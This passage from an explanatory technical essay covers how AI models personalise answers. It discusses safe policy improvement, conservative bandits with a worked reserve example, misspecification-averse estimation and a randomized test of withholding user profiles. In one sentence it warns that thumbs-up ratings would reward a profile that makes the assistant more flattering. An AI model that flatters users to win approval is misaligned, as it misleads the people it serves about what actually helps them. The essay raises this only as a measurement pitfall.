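where π_b is how often the baseline takes that action. With high probability, the new policy does at least as well as the baseline, minus a margin that shrinks as N_min rises. The guarantee is conservative. For ten kinds of user, two possible answers and payoffs between 0 and 1, we calculate that a margin of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 44,000 records of each combination, before any credit for the improvement the records suggest. Laroche and colleagues treat the minimum as a setting to tune. A developer could pool that many records across users, but no single user will supply them.

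This rule has a big advantage over a Bayesian user model, because it relies on how well answers worked and needs no theory of why people write short messages. But it assumes that the recorded payoffs measure what helps users, that future users resemble past ones, and that x includes everything the baseline used to choose its answers. It also assumes that we know the baseline, though Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, show that an estimate from the data can be enough. If the default always gives detailed answers, there will be no records of brief ones, so the rule will copy the default forever.

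Somebody therefore has to try the alternatives. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) shows how to limit the losses from doing so. The designer chooses a fraction α, and the total payoff must never fall below 1 − α times what the default alone would have produced by that point. Before trying an alternative, the method makes a pessimistic estimate of what the total would be after the trial. If that estimate meets the requirement, the method tries the alternative. Otherwise, it uses the default.

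If the default satisfies 60% of users and α is 0.1, the assistant must average at least 0.54. Each default answer then adds 0.06 to its reserve. An untested alternative might satisfy nobody, so a trial could use up 0.54 of the reserve, and the assistant must give nine default answers before each of its first trials. As evidence accumulates that the alternative works, the pessimistic estimate of its payoff rises and each trial requires less reserve. With α = 0, the assistant could never build a reserve, and *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that a learner can't guarantee that it will never do worse than the baseline.

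Wu and colleagues' guarantee for this method holds only if each option's average payoff stays constant. It also covers only the total payoff, so if the assistant pools its reserve across users, a few of them could receive most of the bad trials. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to choices that depend on the user, but assumes payoffs are a weighted sum of known features. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantee may fail for the same reason that a user model does.

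### Planning for a wrong model

Without enough outcome data for such guarantees, a designer can still allow for the possibility that the model is wrong. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, judge an estimate by its worst-case expected loss, minus a penalty for how far the worst case departs from the model:

$$\sup_P \big\{ E_P[\ell] - \lambda\, D(P\,\|\,Q) \big\} \;=\; \lambda \log E_Q\big[e^{\ell/\lambda}\big]$$

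Here Q is the model's distribution, P is any alternative, ℓ is the loss and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A small λ means a lot of concern about misspecification. As λ grows, the result approaches the ordinary expected loss.

We can apply the same formula to the assistant's belief that 75% of the users who write short messages want brief answers. A brief answer then has an expected loss of 0.25, less than the loss of 0.3 from asking. At λ = 1 the adjusted loss is 0.36, so the assistant asks, which is the right decision, and it would also ask at any other λ below about 2. The formula gives the designer no way to choose λ. It also can't help an assistant that is completely certain, because outcomes with zero probability under the model don't affect the adjusted loss.

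Andrews and colleagues find that, with large samples and squared loss, the maximum-likelihood estimate is still the best one even if the researcher has a general worry about misspecification. The best estimate may change if the researcher trusts some of the model's predictions more than others. These findings are compatible with the case for tempering, since the analysis uses a flat prior and tempering helps by moving the assistant back towards an informative one. But they support tempering only the suspect data rather than all of it.

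### Withholding the profile at random

The most direct way to find out whether a profile helps is to withhold it in some conversations, chosen at random, and compare the results:

1. For each request, generate one answer with the profile and one without. Keep the rest of the prompt identical, as Liu and colleagues did with their empty profiles.
2. Before showing either answer, decide whether they differ enough to count as a departure.
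3. Show the user one of the two at random.
4. Compare outcomes on the departures only, separately for each kind of profile entry and request.

The test needs far fewer requests if it looks only at departures. Suppose one request in five leads to a departure, and the profile lowers the share of satisfied users on those requests from 60% to 54%. With an even split, a developer needs about 2,100 departures, or 10,600 requests, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Across all requests, the difference shrinks to 1.2 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 50,000 requests.

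Unlike the missing-feature test, this test doesn't require a theory of how people choose, but it does require a good measure of what helps. Thumbs-up ratings would favour a profile that makes the assistant more flattering, so for personal advice the developer should ask users again some weeks later whether it helped. For tasks with right answers, the developer can check whether the user succeeded. Allergies and explicit instructions should stay in place during the test, because its purpose is to evaluate the assistant's inferences, and ignoring an allergy could hurt someone.

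Users can run a rough version of this test by asking ChatGPT the same question in an ordinary chat and in an unpersonalized temporary one. Project-only memory also keeps preferences for one kind of work from affecting another. These controls let users choose the default when they suspect the profile is making answers worse, but someone who has only seen the two-sentence answer may not know there was a better one.
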